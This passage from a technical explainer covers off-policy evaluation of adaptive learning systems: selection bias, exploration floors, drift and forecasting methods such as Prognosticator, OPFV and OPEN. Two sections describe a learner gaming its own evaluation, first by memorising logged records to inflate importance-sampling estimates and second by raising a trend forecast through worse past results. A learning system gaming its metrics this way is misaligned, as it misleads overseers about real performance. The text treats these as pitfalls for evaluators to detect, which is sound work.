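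Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026) call this double use of the data "double-dipping" in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*. The harm fades as the log grows if the episodes are independent, one policy is clearly best and the set of candidates is reasonably simple, because a large enough log identifies the best policy with little influence from chance. This no longer holds when the best policies are tied. If some patients respond to neither treatment, for example, several policies are equally good, and the one selected is always the one with the most favorable estimation error. A system making small updates will often compare policies that are nearly tied.

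### Choosing on some episodes and testing on others

The standard protection is to choose the policy on one part of the log and estimate its value on the rest. With a half-and-half split, the second estimate for the winner among the 100 equal candidates averages 0.60, which is its true value. But each estimate uses only half the episodes, so its standard deviation rises from 0.05 to 0.071. This also makes the choice less reliable. In the case where true values vary, the winner would be worth about 0.672 instead of 0.689.

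For a learning system, the earlier episodes should do the choosing and the later ones the testing. If the owners chose a policy on the second half and tested it on the first, the test wouldn't be independent, because results in the first half influenced what the learner tried in the second. In the right order, the chosen policy is fixed before the test begins, and the earlier argument for unbiasedness applies. (This holds for one test. Using the same later episodes to judge update after update brings the selection problem back.)

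Whitehouse and colleagues avoid giving up half the log. Before each visit, their method finds the policy that looks best on all earlier visits. It evaluates that policy on the new visit by importance sampling, subtracts the estimate for a baseline policy, and adds the visit to the data for the next choice. The final estimate averages these differences, with less weight on the noisier ones. A version that needs less computation refits the policy in batches that grow with the log.

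The early choices are based on very little data and tend to be poor, which lowers the average. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that in a long log this loss becomes small compared with the standard error, even if several policies tie for best. They reanalysed an adaptive experiment on job assistance for refugees in Jordan, where the original analysis had assumed a single best policy. Their estimates of the benefit from tailoring the assistance to each person were generally more cautious, but they still found a benefit for Syrian refugees.

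### How a learner can exploit the weights

Choosing among 100 policies is mild selection. A learner with a flexible policy can search through vastly more, and it can easily use the importance weights to raise the estimate without improving the policy.

Suppose that the website records each student's name and that each student visits once in week 1. A learner could then find a policy that repeats the recorded action for every student who solved the problem and switches to the other action for everyone else. Failures get a weight of zero. Successes get a weight of 1.25 for a worked example and 5 for a hint, so plain importance sampling gives

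0.8 × 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.30

which is impossible for a success rate. Weighted importance sampling gives 1.00, a perfect score. If names say nothing about who benefits from hints, the true value is about 0.67, and always showing hints would earn 0.80.

The exploit also depends on how the owners code the reward. If a correct answer earned 0 and a wrong one −1, a policy that avoided every recorded action would give every record a weight of zero. Its plain estimate would then be 0, the best possible score, even though none of the records would be relevant to it.

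In both cases the average weight reveals the problem (it is 1.30 in the first and 0 in the second), but a learner that adjusts its policy until the average weight is 1 can still fit the noise. Limiting the candidates to simple policies helps, as does estimating the chosen policy's value from the next week's visits, which the learner hasn't seen. If the same students come back under the same conditions and the old policy still chooses for them, the estimate for the memorising policy will average 0.67.

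### How a learner stops being measurable

As a learner becomes more certain which action is best, it tries the others less often. That usually raises the reward, but it leaves less evidence for the comparison that separated the update's effect from the environment's in the first example. The website's owners still want to know what the old policy, which chose worked examples 80% of the time, would be earning now. The next table uses effective sample size to show how many visits under the old policy would be as informative as 1,000 recorded visits.

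| Chance that the current policy shows a worked example | What 1,000 visits are equivalent to |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 457 |
| 0.05 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 2 |

The old policy has no support once the chance reaches zero, and long before then its estimate rests on only a few students. Zhan and colleagues call this deterioration "drifting overlap", and it can affect some situations much more than others. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. In an estimate of that treatment's value, most treated patients have a weight of 5, but a treated high-risk patient has a weight of 1,000.

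Whether a log can be used for reweighting depends on the learning algorithm. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far, so its log is usable as long as the engineers can calculate that probability. Upper-confidence-bound methods always take the action with the highest plausible value. Their choice is deterministic given the past, so their logs, like a PID controller's, are useless for reweighting.

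### Keeping some exploration

The most direct remedy is to give every action a minimum probability, as suggested earlier. Suppose the success rate for hints is 0.2 higher than for worked examples, as in week 2, and the site would otherwise always show hints. Showing a worked example on 5% of visits then means one fewer correct answer per hundred visits, on average.

Many theoretical results use an exploration floor that falls in proportion to t^(−α) at visit t, so a larger α means less exploration. Zhan and colleagues' intervals require α below 0.5, but Whitehouse and colleagues note that standard learners with such a floor keep the best guaranteed rate of learning only if α is at least 0.5. Efficient learning and valid intervals therefore seemed to conflict. Whitehouse and colleagues' own estimator works for any α below 1, partly because it estimates an improvement over a baseline rather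 than a policy's value by itself.

That guarantee applies to very long logs. With a floor of exactly t^(−0.8), an unpromising action would get about 27 trials in the first 10,000 visits, compared with about 200 at α = 0.5. A shrinking floor also suits a single analysis at the end of an experiment better than continuous monitoring. An overseer interested in current performance needs recent trials, but after a million visits with α = 0.5, the latest 10,000 would include only about ten trials of that action. A constant floor loses more reward but provides trials at a steady rate.

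An *entropy bonus* encourages exploration less strictly. It adds λ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If the success rates are known, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(success rate / λ). At λ = 0.1 and the week 2 rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the site would show a worked example on about 12% of visits. If the gap between the rates were 0.5 instead of 0.2, that share would fall to 0.7%. The bonus limits the use of actions that look bad, which is good for students, but it does not guarantee a useful minimum. An action that looks bad because of early bad luck may not be tried often enough to correct its estimated success rate.

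### Training a policy to be easier to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, make accurate evaluation part of what the policy learns. Training maximises

expected return − β × (mean squared error of the estimated return)

where β sets the importance of accuracy. The estimate comes from something like a driving test. The policy acts briefly from a few fixed starting points, and an *evaluator*, a neural network, uses the results to predict its return from other starting points.

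If the evaluator is fixed, raising β can never increase the return of the best policy under this objective. Raising β also never increases the error, so if the return did rise, the new policy would have a higher return and no more error than the old one, and the lower β would already have selected it. In three simple video games, raising β with a fixed evaluator reduced both the error and the return. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the policy, returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and the error generally remained low.

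Deshmukh and colleagues also ran experiments on three simulated robots, with 20 training runs for each method. They compared their own policy and evaluator with ordinary training followed by standard off-policy estimation. The errors are mean absolute errors in each task's reward units.

| | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, fitted Q-evaluation | 29.19 | 62.22 | 46.58 |
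| Ordinary policy, per-decision importance sampling | 5.28 | 37.33 | 28.38 |
| Ordinary policy, doubly robust | 7.29 | 35.30 | 15.80 |
| Evaluation-aware policy, learned evaluator | 4.18 | 13.90 | 16.47 |
| Return relative to ordinary training | 1.052 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The gain on Reacher is large and comes with no measurable loss of return. On Ant, the difference from the doubly robust estimator is well within the noise. The comparison isn't quite even, because the evaluator uses fresh behaviour from the policy it is evaluating, while the standard estimators use only the training log. These extra steps make up less than 1% of the data, but they may be unusually informative.

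A navigation task helps separate the policy's contribution from the evaluator's. The test took place in an open field, while the real task had obstacles and smaller steps. The learned evaluator's error was 1.65. The standard estimator that did best on the ordinary policy had an error of 2.11 there and 1.97 on the evaluation-aware policy. So most of the improvement seems to come from the better evaluator, and little from the policy being easier for other estimators to evaluate. The average return was slightly lower, at −4.78 against −4.61, but that gap is also within the noise.

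As a side effect, the training procedure favours predictable policies as well as measurable ones. It compares the prediction with the return of a single episode, so the penalty includes the natural variation in returns even when the prediction is perfect. A policy that always earns 1 would incur no penalty, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability would, although both average 1. Favouring predictable policies may be welcome in medicine, but it changes the system's objective.

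The method also estimates the performance of only the policy being tested. It doesn't ensure that the log keeps including alternative actions, so the website's owners would still need a minimum rate of exploration to estimate what their old policy would have earned.

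## Tracking and forecasting a policy's performance when outside conditions change

The website's updated policy would have earned 0.71 in week 1 but only 0.54 in week 2, because the problems got harder. A single estimate from both weeks' records would fall in between and would not be accurate for either week. When conditions keep changing, an overseer needs an estimate for each period and often a forecast for the next one. Most methods for this assume that the change comes from outside the system. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, by Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, calls this passive non-stationarity to distinguish it from change caused by the system's own actions.

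### One estimate for each episode

Per-decision importance sampling produces an estimate for every episode before it averages them. The estimate for episode i, Ĵᵢ(π), uses only that episode's records, so it is right on average for the conditions of that episode, whatever happened before or after. In order, these estimates form a time series of the return the target policy would have received. The owners don't need to keep their old policies to compute it, because the log contains the propensities.

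An estimate from a single visit is noisy. For the updated policy, a single visit in week 1 gives an estimate of 0, 0.375 or 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.23. Averaging 4,000 visits a week reduces the standard error to about 0.02, so a drift of a few hundredths a week starts to show.

Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) plotted such a series in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, using three years of orders per visit to the website of an Adobe customer. They used the behaviour policy as the target, so every weight was 1 and the weights added no noise. Orders per visit still rose a great deal, and the difference between the first 500 days and the next 500 was statistically significant.

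### Why averages lag behind a trend

Suppose a policy's value rises by 0.033 a week. After five weeks, the records are two weeks old on average, so pooling them gives an estimate 0.066 below the policy's current value. The gap grows as more weeks are pooled. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) proved in *When People Change their Mind* that if the value can change by at most k per period, the bias of the pooled estimate after t periods is at most k(t − 1)/2, a limit reached when the value moves steadily in one direction by k per period.

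The simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, which uses only the latest τ periods. Its bias is at most k(τ − 1)/2 however long the log is, but its variance is proportional to 1/τ. If the weekly standard error is 0.02, the most accurate window is one week for a policy whose value rises by 0.033 a week and two weeks for one whose value falls by 0.013 a week. The right window therefore depends on the speed of the drift, which the overseer usually doesn't know and which can differ between policies evaluated from the same log.

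Jagerman and colleagues also studied *exponential decay*, which multiplies a record's weight by α for each period of its age. In a long log, the bias is at most kα/(1 − α) and the variance is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of a single period. With α = 0.5, the bias bound and variance equal those of a three-period window, so choosing between a window and decay matters much less than choosing τ or α. On recommendation data from the music service LastFM and the bookmarking service Delicious, both methods were much more accurate than pooling, whether users' tastes changed gradually or abruptly.

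Their analysis assumes that the noise in the estimates stays constant, which they justify by keeping the behaviour policy fixed. A learning system breaks that assumption because every update changes the behaviour policy, and the estimates for a policy get noisier as the system takes that policy's preferred actions less often. After an update, a window that used to be long enough can easily be too short.

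### Using old records without the lag

A sliding window discards old rewards because they are out of date. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) instead use old rewards to fit a reward model, then apply the doubly robust formula to only the newest records. The formula corrects the model's predictions using current rewards, so an outdated model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. They assume that conditions change at known times and stay fixed in between.

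Their *regression-assisted* estimator also updates the model. If r̂ is the old prediction, it uses the newest records to fit

β₁ + β₂ r̂

to current rewards, giving each record its importance weight. For the website's two actions, the line 0.067 + 0.667 r̂ converts the week 1 success rates (0.5 and 0.8) exactly into the week 2 rates (0.4 and 0.6). With many situations the fit would only be approximate, but the new records would still have to supply just two numbers instead of a whole new model. Fitting them on the records used for the estimate adds a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If r̂ is left out and only β₁ remains, the formula becomes weighted importance sampling.

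This method would help very little on the website. Suppose the owners have 100 visits from week 2 and want to estimate the old policy's performance, which is 0.44. The typical error is about 0.083 with importance sampling and 0.073 with the doubly robust estimator using the week 1 model. Updating the model barely reduces the error further, and weighted importance sampling does about as well without any model. There is little for a model to predict because every student is alike and the two success rates are close. The method should help more when rewards vary widely between situations and the old model captures much of that variation.

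Liu and colleagues tested the regression-assisted estimator on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with about 2,000 users and 24 periods of 60 days. The accuracy of the sliding-window estimators depended heavily on the length of the window, and adding just one earlier period made their 95% confidence intervals unreliable. The regression-assisted estimator was much less sensitive to how many old periods its model used. It also had the narrowest intervals of the methods whose intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

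### From a series to a forecast

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's performance this week may be out of date next week. Thomas and colleagues proposed treating the problem as ordinary time-series prediction, using a standard forecasting method to predict the next value from the series of past estimates. They used ARIMA, a family of models that predicts a series from its recent values, changes and errors.

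They first tested it on a simulated car climbing a hill. To imitate wear on the tyres, they reduced the car's acceleration by about 31% over 20,000 episodes. The forecasts had a typical error of 17, compared with 68 for the average of all earlier estimates. On data from three companies' websites, forecasting roughly halved the error where conditions had changed a lot (0.0033 against 0.0068), reduced it by about 14% where they had changed a little, and made no difference where they had hardly changed.

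Nobody knew the target policy's true performance on the companies' data, so Thomas and colleagues compared each prediction with the next estimate in the series. The noise in that estimate raises the measured error of both methods, so the figures probably understate the relative advantage of forecasting. However, the average of the whole log is a weak baseline when there is a trend, and they didn't include a sliding window in the comparison.

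An overseer can run the same comparison on any series by forecasting each past week from the weeks before it. Smoothing the series first reintroduces the lag. If a policy's value rises by 0.033 a week, averaging neighbouring weeks before fitting a line puts the line half a week behind and makes the forecast about 0.017 too low. Liu and colleagues similarly found that some sliding-window estimators gave poor forecasts of the next period even though they were accurate for the current one. They suggest that a forecasting method can average out noise in the estimates but can't remove their bias.

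### How Prognosticator fits the trend

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduces Prognosticator, a learning algorithm that searches for the policy with the best predicted performance. It makes each prediction by fitting a least-squares curve to estimates of the target policy's past performance and extending the curve into the future.

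The curve needs a *basis*, a short list of numbers φ(i) that describes the date of episode i. For a straight line, φ(i) contains i and the constant 1. Adding i² allows the line to bend, and a *Fourier basis* uses waves of different frequencies. If Φ is the table with one row φ(i) per episode and Y is the column of estimates Ĵᵢ(π), the coefficients that minimise the squared errors are

c = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀY

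and the forecast for δ episodes after the last one, k, is

Ĵₖ₊δ(π) = φ(k + δ) c

This takes little compute because the basis usually contains only a few numbers. It also avoids modelling the students or the problems. The method only has to track the combined effect of changes in the environment on one policy's performance, however complicated those changes are.

The formula is equivalent to a weighted sum of the past estimates. The weights depend on the dates and the basis but not on the estimates, and they add up to 1 if the basis includes a constant.

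### Two policies over five weeks

Suppose the owners have estimated what two policies would have earned in each of the last five weeks, and want to choose one for week 6. The last column gives each week's weight in a straight-line forecast.

| Week | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Forecast weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
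| 5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Forecast for week 6 | 0.635 | 0.669 | |

Policy 1 averages 0.674 and loses 0.013 a week, while policy 2 averages 0.570 and gains 0.033 a week. Week 6 is three weeks after the middle of the series, so the forecasts are 0.674 − 3 × 0.013 = 0.635 for policy 1 and 0.570 + 3 × 0.033 = 0.669 for policy 2. Policy 2 is therefore forecast to perform better in week 6, although it was worse in every earlier week.

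Neither pooling nor a sliding window could produce this result, because both average the weeks using weights of zero or more, and policy 2 was behind in every week. Policy 1 leads by 0.104 on the five-week average, by 0.035 over the last two weeks and by 0.02 in week 5.

Some weights are negative because a high value early in the series makes the line rise less steeply. If policy 2's estimate for week 1 had been 0.60 instead of 0.50, its forecast would have been 0.04 lower. Weeks 1 and 2, when policy 2 was furthest behind, add 0.095 to its predicted lead, and the other three weeks subtract 0.061, leaving a lead of 0.034.

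The forecast is also noisier than an average. If the weekly estimates have independent errors and a standard error of 0.02 each, the standard error is 0.009 for the five-week average and 0.021 for the forecast. If the two policies' forecast errors were unrelated, the difference between the forecasts would have a standard error of about 0.030, so a lead of 0.034 is weak evidence for switching.

The forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. Policy 2's gains slowed in week 5, and a curve that can bend once gives forecasts of 0.640 and 0.654, which cuts Policy 2's lead to 0.014. That curve also doubles the standard error of each forecast to about 0.043. Five weeks of data aren't enough to tell which shape is right.

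Extending the line further makes the problem worse. By week 17, it would give policy 2 a success rate of 1.03, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Some extrapolation may be unavoidable, though, if the owners can update the policy only every few weeks. In that case, Chandak and colleagues average the forecasts over the period until the next update. For weeks 6 to 8, the averages are 0.622 for policy 1 and 0.702 for policy 2. Policy 2's predicted lead grows to 0.080, but more of that lead depends on the trend continuing.

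### Searching for the best forecast

Prognosticator adjusts the policy to raise the forecast, so it favours policies that would have done *worse* in some past episodes. This is reasonable if poor early results are a sign of a rising trend, but a policy can also get a higher forecast this way without improving. Suppose the log records the topic of each problem, and addition came up only in week 1. A policy that gave the less helpful response to addition problems would have a lower estimate for week 1 and therefore a higher forecast, without being any better at fractions.

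Chandak and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mix of opening situations stays the same from episode to episode, which isn't true in a school curriculum.

Choosing the policy with the highest forecast from a large set also raises the selection problem again. In the five-week example, forecasts have more than twice the standard error of plain averages, so the chosen policy's value is likely to be overestimated by more than twice as much if the candidates are equally good and their errors are unrelated. Prognosticator uses an entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring, and Chandak and colleagues found that performance was particularly sensitive to the size of the bonus. When it was too small, the policy overfitted the forecast and became nearly deterministic, which made later estimates noisier, while too large a bonus kept the policy from adapting quickly.

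### Reducing the noise

The ordinary version of Prognosticator fits its curve to the weighted rewards themselves. On the website, a successful hint is a point at 3.5, a successful worked example is at 0.375, and every failure is at 0. An episode that the target policy would almost never produce becomes a point near 0, even if its return was high, and pulls the curve down.

The weighted variant uses the actual returns and lets each importance weight determine how much its episode matters. It chooses the coefficients c that minimise

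Σᵢ wᵢ (Gᵢ − φ(i)c)²

where wᵢ is the weight of the whole episode. All points on the website are now at 0 or 1, and a hint counts about nine times as much as a worked example. An episode with a weight near zero has almost no influence. If the basis contains only a constant, this gives weighted importance sampling, and it likewise accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

### Tests in simulated environments

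Chandak and colleagues tested both variants in three simulated environments and controlled how fast conditions changed. In one, a recommender chose among five items whose rewards rose and fell in cycles. In another, an agent had 15 steps to reach a moving goal. The third simulated type 1 diabetes. The policy controlled insulin for one day per episode while the patient's body shifted back and forth between two known settings.

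Experiments compared Prognosticator with two other algorithms: ONPG, which kept adjusting its policy to the latest episodes only, and FTRL-PG, which maximised average performance over all past episodes. When conditions stayed constant, the three performed almost equally well on the recommendation task, and FTRL-PG had a slight advantage on both that task and the moving-goal task. As changes became faster, ONPG and FTRL-PG lost much more reward than Prognosticator. FTRL-PG fell furthest behind because it kept optimising for past conditions.

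On diabetes control, the unweighted variant did no better than FTRL-PG. The insulin dose is continuous, which made the importance weights very noisy and hid the trend. The weighted variant performed well at every speed of change and was the best method overall. ONPG did poorly throughout because it discarded too much data.

These results probably show Prognosticator under favourable conditions. For each algorithm and environment, Chandak and colleagues tried 2,000 combinations of settings and reported the best, which nobody could do with a live system. The recommender's rewards moved in cycles, which suit the Fourier basis they used. A straight-line basis performed poorly on the same task, although one with higher powers of time did well. Chandak and colleagues also measured the reward lost by the learned policies, not the accuracy of the forecasts, so their experiments are only indirect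 evidence for using the forecasts in monitoring.

### When the trend misleads

The method assumes that performance changes smoothly. Suppose a policy earned 0.70 for three weeks and then 0.50 for two weeks after the school switched to a harder textbook. A straight line fitted to all five weeks predicts 0.44 for week 6, because it extends the single drop into a continuing decline. If nothing further changes, the correct value is 0.50, the average of the last two weeks. The five-week average of 0.62 is further off than the line, so a forecast can still be more accurate than pooling after a jump.

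Chandak and colleagues also assume that noise does not carry over from one episode to the next. If a flu outbreak lowers results for two weeks in a row, the dip can look like a trend. In the five-week example, suppose the errors of neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, which halved with each further week. The forecast's standard error would be about 1.23 times that of a weekly estimate, compared with 1.05 times if the errors were independent. Chandak and colleagues suggest using other forecasting functions, and methods that detect breaks in a series, to relax both assumptions.

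The main theoretical guarantees cover only the case in which conditions don't change. In that case, the ordinary forecast is unbiased, the weighted one may be biased, and both converge to the true value as the log grows. Looking for a trend when there isn't one therefore does no lasting harm, though the forecast is noisier than an average in the meantime. Extending the guarantees to changing conditions requires a basis that can represent the actual trend of every policy, and the overseer can't confirm in advance that a basis does this.

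The proofs also assume that the estimates are independent. That holds if the behaviour policy is fixed or changes on a schedule set in advance, but not if it learns from earlier episodes. Chandak and colleagues expect the results to hold for learning systems too, but haven't proved it. Convergence still needs a proof, but the ordinary forecast remains unbiased for a target policy chosen in advance under constant conditions, because each estimate is right on average given the past and the forecast weights are fixed numbers that add up to 1.

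### Borrowing from similar dates

Some changes repeat. If students do worse at weekends, last weekend's data may predict next Saturday's results better than more recent weekday data does. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an estimator called OPFV.

The analyst first sorts dates into categories, such as weekday and weekend or the four seasons. Write c(t) for the category of time t, t′ for the future date and p for the share of the log in the same category as t′. With a reward model r̂ that also takes the date into account, the estimate is

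(1/n) Σᵢ { m(tᵢ) wᵢ [rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)] + Σₐ π(a|sᵢ, t′) r̂(sᵢ, t′, a) }

where m(tᵢ) is 1/p if c(tᵢ) = c(t′) and 0 otherwise. This is the doubly robust formula with an additional weight for the date. The model predicts rewards on the future date, and only records from similar dates correct its errors.

Suppose a policy earns 0.70 on weekdays and 0.40 at weekends, with equal numbers of visits each day. The average over all visits is about 0.61. To estimate next Saturday's value, OPFV gives weekend records a date weight of 3.5 and weekday records a weight of zero. If the pattern continues, its estimate averages the correct 0.40, even with a reward model that predicts zero everywhere. However, the weekday records, which are five-sevenths of the data, no longer help to correct the model.

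Besides support for the target policy's actions, the estimator requires some dates in the log to be in the right category. Under these conditions, Shimizu and colleagues show that the bias is the average, over past dates in that category, of

(true reward then − true reward on the future date) − (the model's prediction of that difference)

The bias disappears if rewards are the same on all dates in a category, or if the model correctly predicts how they change. Suppose the problems get harder and the true value falls from 0.40 on earlier weekends to 0.35 next Saturday. If the model predicts a fall of only 0.03, OPFV gives 0.37, which is 0.02 too high.

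As written, the formula also requires the mix of situations to stay the same, because it averages the model's predictions over every student in the log. If mostly strong students visit at weekends, an estimate for weekends would average over the wrong group.

Narrower categories reduce the bias but leave fewer records in each category. Shimizu and colleagues choose among candidate categories by minimising an estimate of the squared bias plus the variance. They estimate the bias by comparing each candidate with the narrowest one, which should have the least. This comparison can't help if even the narrowest category groups together dates that differ in important ways.

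In Shimizu and colleagues' simulations, the log covered one year and the target dates fell in the next. OPFV's estimates tracked the differences between eight seasons, while Prognosticator's forecasts were sometimes far off. OPFV's advantage disappeared when the season accounted for a fifth or less of the expected reward. They conclude that there is no reason to use existing methods when conditions change. That seems too strong, because the seasonal part of the simulated rewards repeated exactly every year. The reward model was a random forest, which predicts averages of logged rewards and so can't extend a rising or falling trend beyond the end of the log. A fitted line may well do better for a policy that improves steadily every week.

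They also tested a version of OPFV that learns policies, using data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. It learned from about a month of records, and they evaluated its policies on the following month. The reward was the share of a video's length that the user watched, which can exceed 1 if the user replays it. OPFV's policies had an average value of 1.67 with automatically chosen date categories and 1.60 with days of the week. The average was 1.39 for Prognosticator's policies and 1.48 for those of a method based on an ordinary reward model.

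The differences are uncertain. Each average covers ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 for the best version of OPFV and 0.31 for the reward-model method. The gap of 0.19 between their averages is smaller than its standard error of about 0.22. The values are also off-policy estimates from the second month's log, and nobody ran the policies on the app.

Chandak and colleagues state in their paper on Prognosticator that the method requires performance to change smoothly, with no breaks or jumps. Shimizu and colleagues instead describe it as a method for abrupt changes that doesn't apply to smooth ones. This may be because they divide the log into periods with fixed conditions before fitting the curve, but a smooth curve is still unsuitable for sudden changes between those periods.

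Longer cycles require longer logs. A month of records contains each day of the week four or five times, but the owners need at least a year of records to use last December's data in forecasting the next December. A system that updates frequently may now often take actions it rarely took a year ago, so the records from the matching season can have the most extreme importance weights.

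## When the system's own actions change the environment

The forecasts described so far assume that the system's actions don't affect how conditions change. That is false when the system's own actions cause some of the change. Chandak and colleagues illustrate this *self-caused change* with a toy example of a robot that does one task a day. The robot earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, because running gets the task done sooner. But running also wears the motors, so the robot earns slightly less on every later day, whether it walks or runs.

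Suppose each run wears the motors and reduces all later returns by 1%. A robot that runs every day earns 10, then 9.9, then 9.8. After 23 runs, running earns less per day than the 8 that walking earns on fresh motors. After 48 days, the robot has earned 383 in total, slightly less than the 384 it would have earned by always walking. Yet on any given day, running still earns 25% more than walking would on the same motors.

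### Why the log hides the damage

Suppose the log covers 100 days of a policy that runs on one day in ten and reduces later returns by 0.1% a day on average. The owners want to evaluate a policy that runs on nine days in ten, which would reduce later returns by 0.9% a day.

| Expected daily return | Fresh motors | After the 100 logged days | After 100 more days of mostly walking | After 100 days of mostly running instead |
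|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly walking | 8.20 | 7.42 | 6.71 | 3.00 |
| Mostly running | 9.80 | 8.87 | 8.02 | 3.59 |

The mostly-running policy is better in every column, because each column compares the two policies on the same motors. But the owners' choice of policy also determines which column they end up in. After another 100 days, they will be earning 6.71 a day if they keep the old policy and 3.59 if they switch.

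The log's estimates are correct on average, and a policy of mostly running would have earned 8.87 on the day after the log ends. A method that assumes outside change, such as Prognosticator, would extrapolate the slow decline from 9.80 to 8.87 and wrongly forecast about 8.02. Chandak and colleagues point out that such a method would select running every day and treat the damage as externally caused, which would make the damage worse.

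The owners could in principle treat the whole log as one long episode and reweight all of it, but after 100 days the mean squared weight would be around 10⁹¹. State-visit weights avoid multiplying ratios across the whole log, but they only work if the system keeps returning to the same states, and worn motors don't recover. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about healthcare, where nobody can replay earlier years.

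### Weighting twice

Their method, OPEN, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2022, needs the weights of only two neighbouring episodes at a time. It starts from the series of estimates Ĵᵢ(π) described earlier, one for each episode. It then estimates how the target policy's performance would change from one episode to the next if the target policy were the one acting. For this it uses

wᵢ × Ĵᵢ₊₁(π)

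where wᵢ is the importance weight of the whole of episode i. The estimate Ĵᵢ₊₁(π) already includes the weight for episode i + 1, which corrects for what the behaviour policy did in that episode. The extra wᵢ corrects for how the behaviour policy's actions in episode i changed the environment.

If the robot has fresh motors today, the mostly running policy has a value of 9.80 the next day if the robot walks today and 9.702 if it runs. The robot walks on most of the logged days, so the plain average of the next day's value is 9.790. Reweighting gives each running day a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and each walking day a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The reweighted average is 9.712, which is the correct value after a day under the target policy. Reweighting therefore raises the estimated daily loss from 0.010 to 0.088.

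The second weight greatly reduces the effective sample size. Pairs of consecutive running days have a combined weight of 81 but make up only 1% of the pairs in the log. The mean squared weight of a pair is about 66, so a log of 2,000 days gives an estimate about as precise as one from 30 pairs recorded under the target policy.

An overseer can leave out the second weight if the environment changes only because of outside causes. The weight also makes no difference when the behaviour and target policies are the same, because every weight is then 1. The past trend already includes the damage that policy does, so the overseer doesn't need to separate it from outside change. If the system keeps updating, though, the two policies soon differ.

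### Why noise flattens the fitted slope

OPEN next fits a rule that predicts the target policy's next performance from its current performance, and applies the rule repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Fitting the rule by ordinary regression, with each estimate as the input and the next one as the output, would bias the slope because the inputs are noisy.

Suppose a policy's weekly value drifts around a long-run average, and on average 0.9 of any gap from that average remains a week later. Suppose also that the noise in the weekly estimates has four times the variance of the true values. When an estimate is 0.10 above average, only a fifth of that gap is real on average, and the rest is luck that won't carry over. The true value is therefore about 0.02 above average this week and 0.018 above it next week. The regression finds a slope of 0.018 / 0.10 = 0.18 instead of 0.9. In general,

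fitted slope = true slope × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

More weeks of data don't help, because the fitted slope converges to the wrong number. Noise in the output is less harmful because it makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. With the correct slope, a gap of 0.10 would still be 0.059 after five weeks. With a slope of 0.18, it would vanish almost at once, so the forecast would miss most of the trend.

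Noise this large can easily occur. If the updated website policy's true weekly value had a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise variance in averages of about 150 visits a week would be four times the signal variance. In a series of single visits, it would be about 600 times the signal variance.

### The previous estimate as an instrument

The solution comes from statistics and economics. *Least Squares Policy Iteration with Instrumental Variables vs. Direct Policy Search* (2014) defines an *instrumental variable* as a variable correlated with the inputs of a regression but not with the errors in the inputs or the outputs. It traces the use of instruments in reinforcement learning to Bradtke and Barto in 1996. Chandak and colleagues propose using the estimate from week i − 1 as the instrument for the estimate in week i.

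The method has two stages. It first predicts each week's estimate from the previous one, and then regresses the following week's estimate on that prediction. With a single past value, the resulting slope is

(covariance of estimates two weeks apart) / (covariance of estimates one week apart)

If the true values have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.9 one week apart and 0.81 two weeks apart. The noise doesn't change either covariance, because it is unrelated from week to week. The ratio is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9, the correct slope. Ordinary regression divides 0.9 by the variance of the estimates, which is 1 + 4 = 5, and gets 0.18.

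When the system's actions change the environment, what happens in one episode affects the next, so the episodes are not independent. The estimator still works because each estimate is right on average for whatever state the earlier episodes left the environment in. Knowing the previous estimate therefore doesn't help predict the next one's error.

Off-policy, the weight wᵢ appears in both the input and the output of the regression. An episode with a very large weight can raise both numbers together, so plain regression can be wrong in either direction. Chandak and colleagues' derivation of the flattened slope leaves out this problem because it treats the noise in the input and output as uncorrelated. The instrument fixes this problem too, because the previous estimate doesn't contain wᵢ.

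The disadvantage is more variance. In the example, successive estimates have a correlation of only 0.18, and over 100 weeks chance can easily move that by more than 0.1. The denominator may then be close to zero, which makes the slope far too large. Chandak and colleagues found that plain importance-sampling estimates made a weak instrument. In their experiments they used the observed return and a weighted estimate that draws only on episodes up to that point. They also used the importance weights to weight the squared errors, as the weighted version of Prognosticator does. They proved that the fitted slope converges to the true one for straight-line rules with one past value, but not for the longer histories they used in practice.

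The same bias affects value models. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that it arises when analysts fit Q by minimising the squared gap between each prediction and the next reward plus the next prediction. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids it by keeping the previous round's model fixed during each fit.

### What past performance has to reveal

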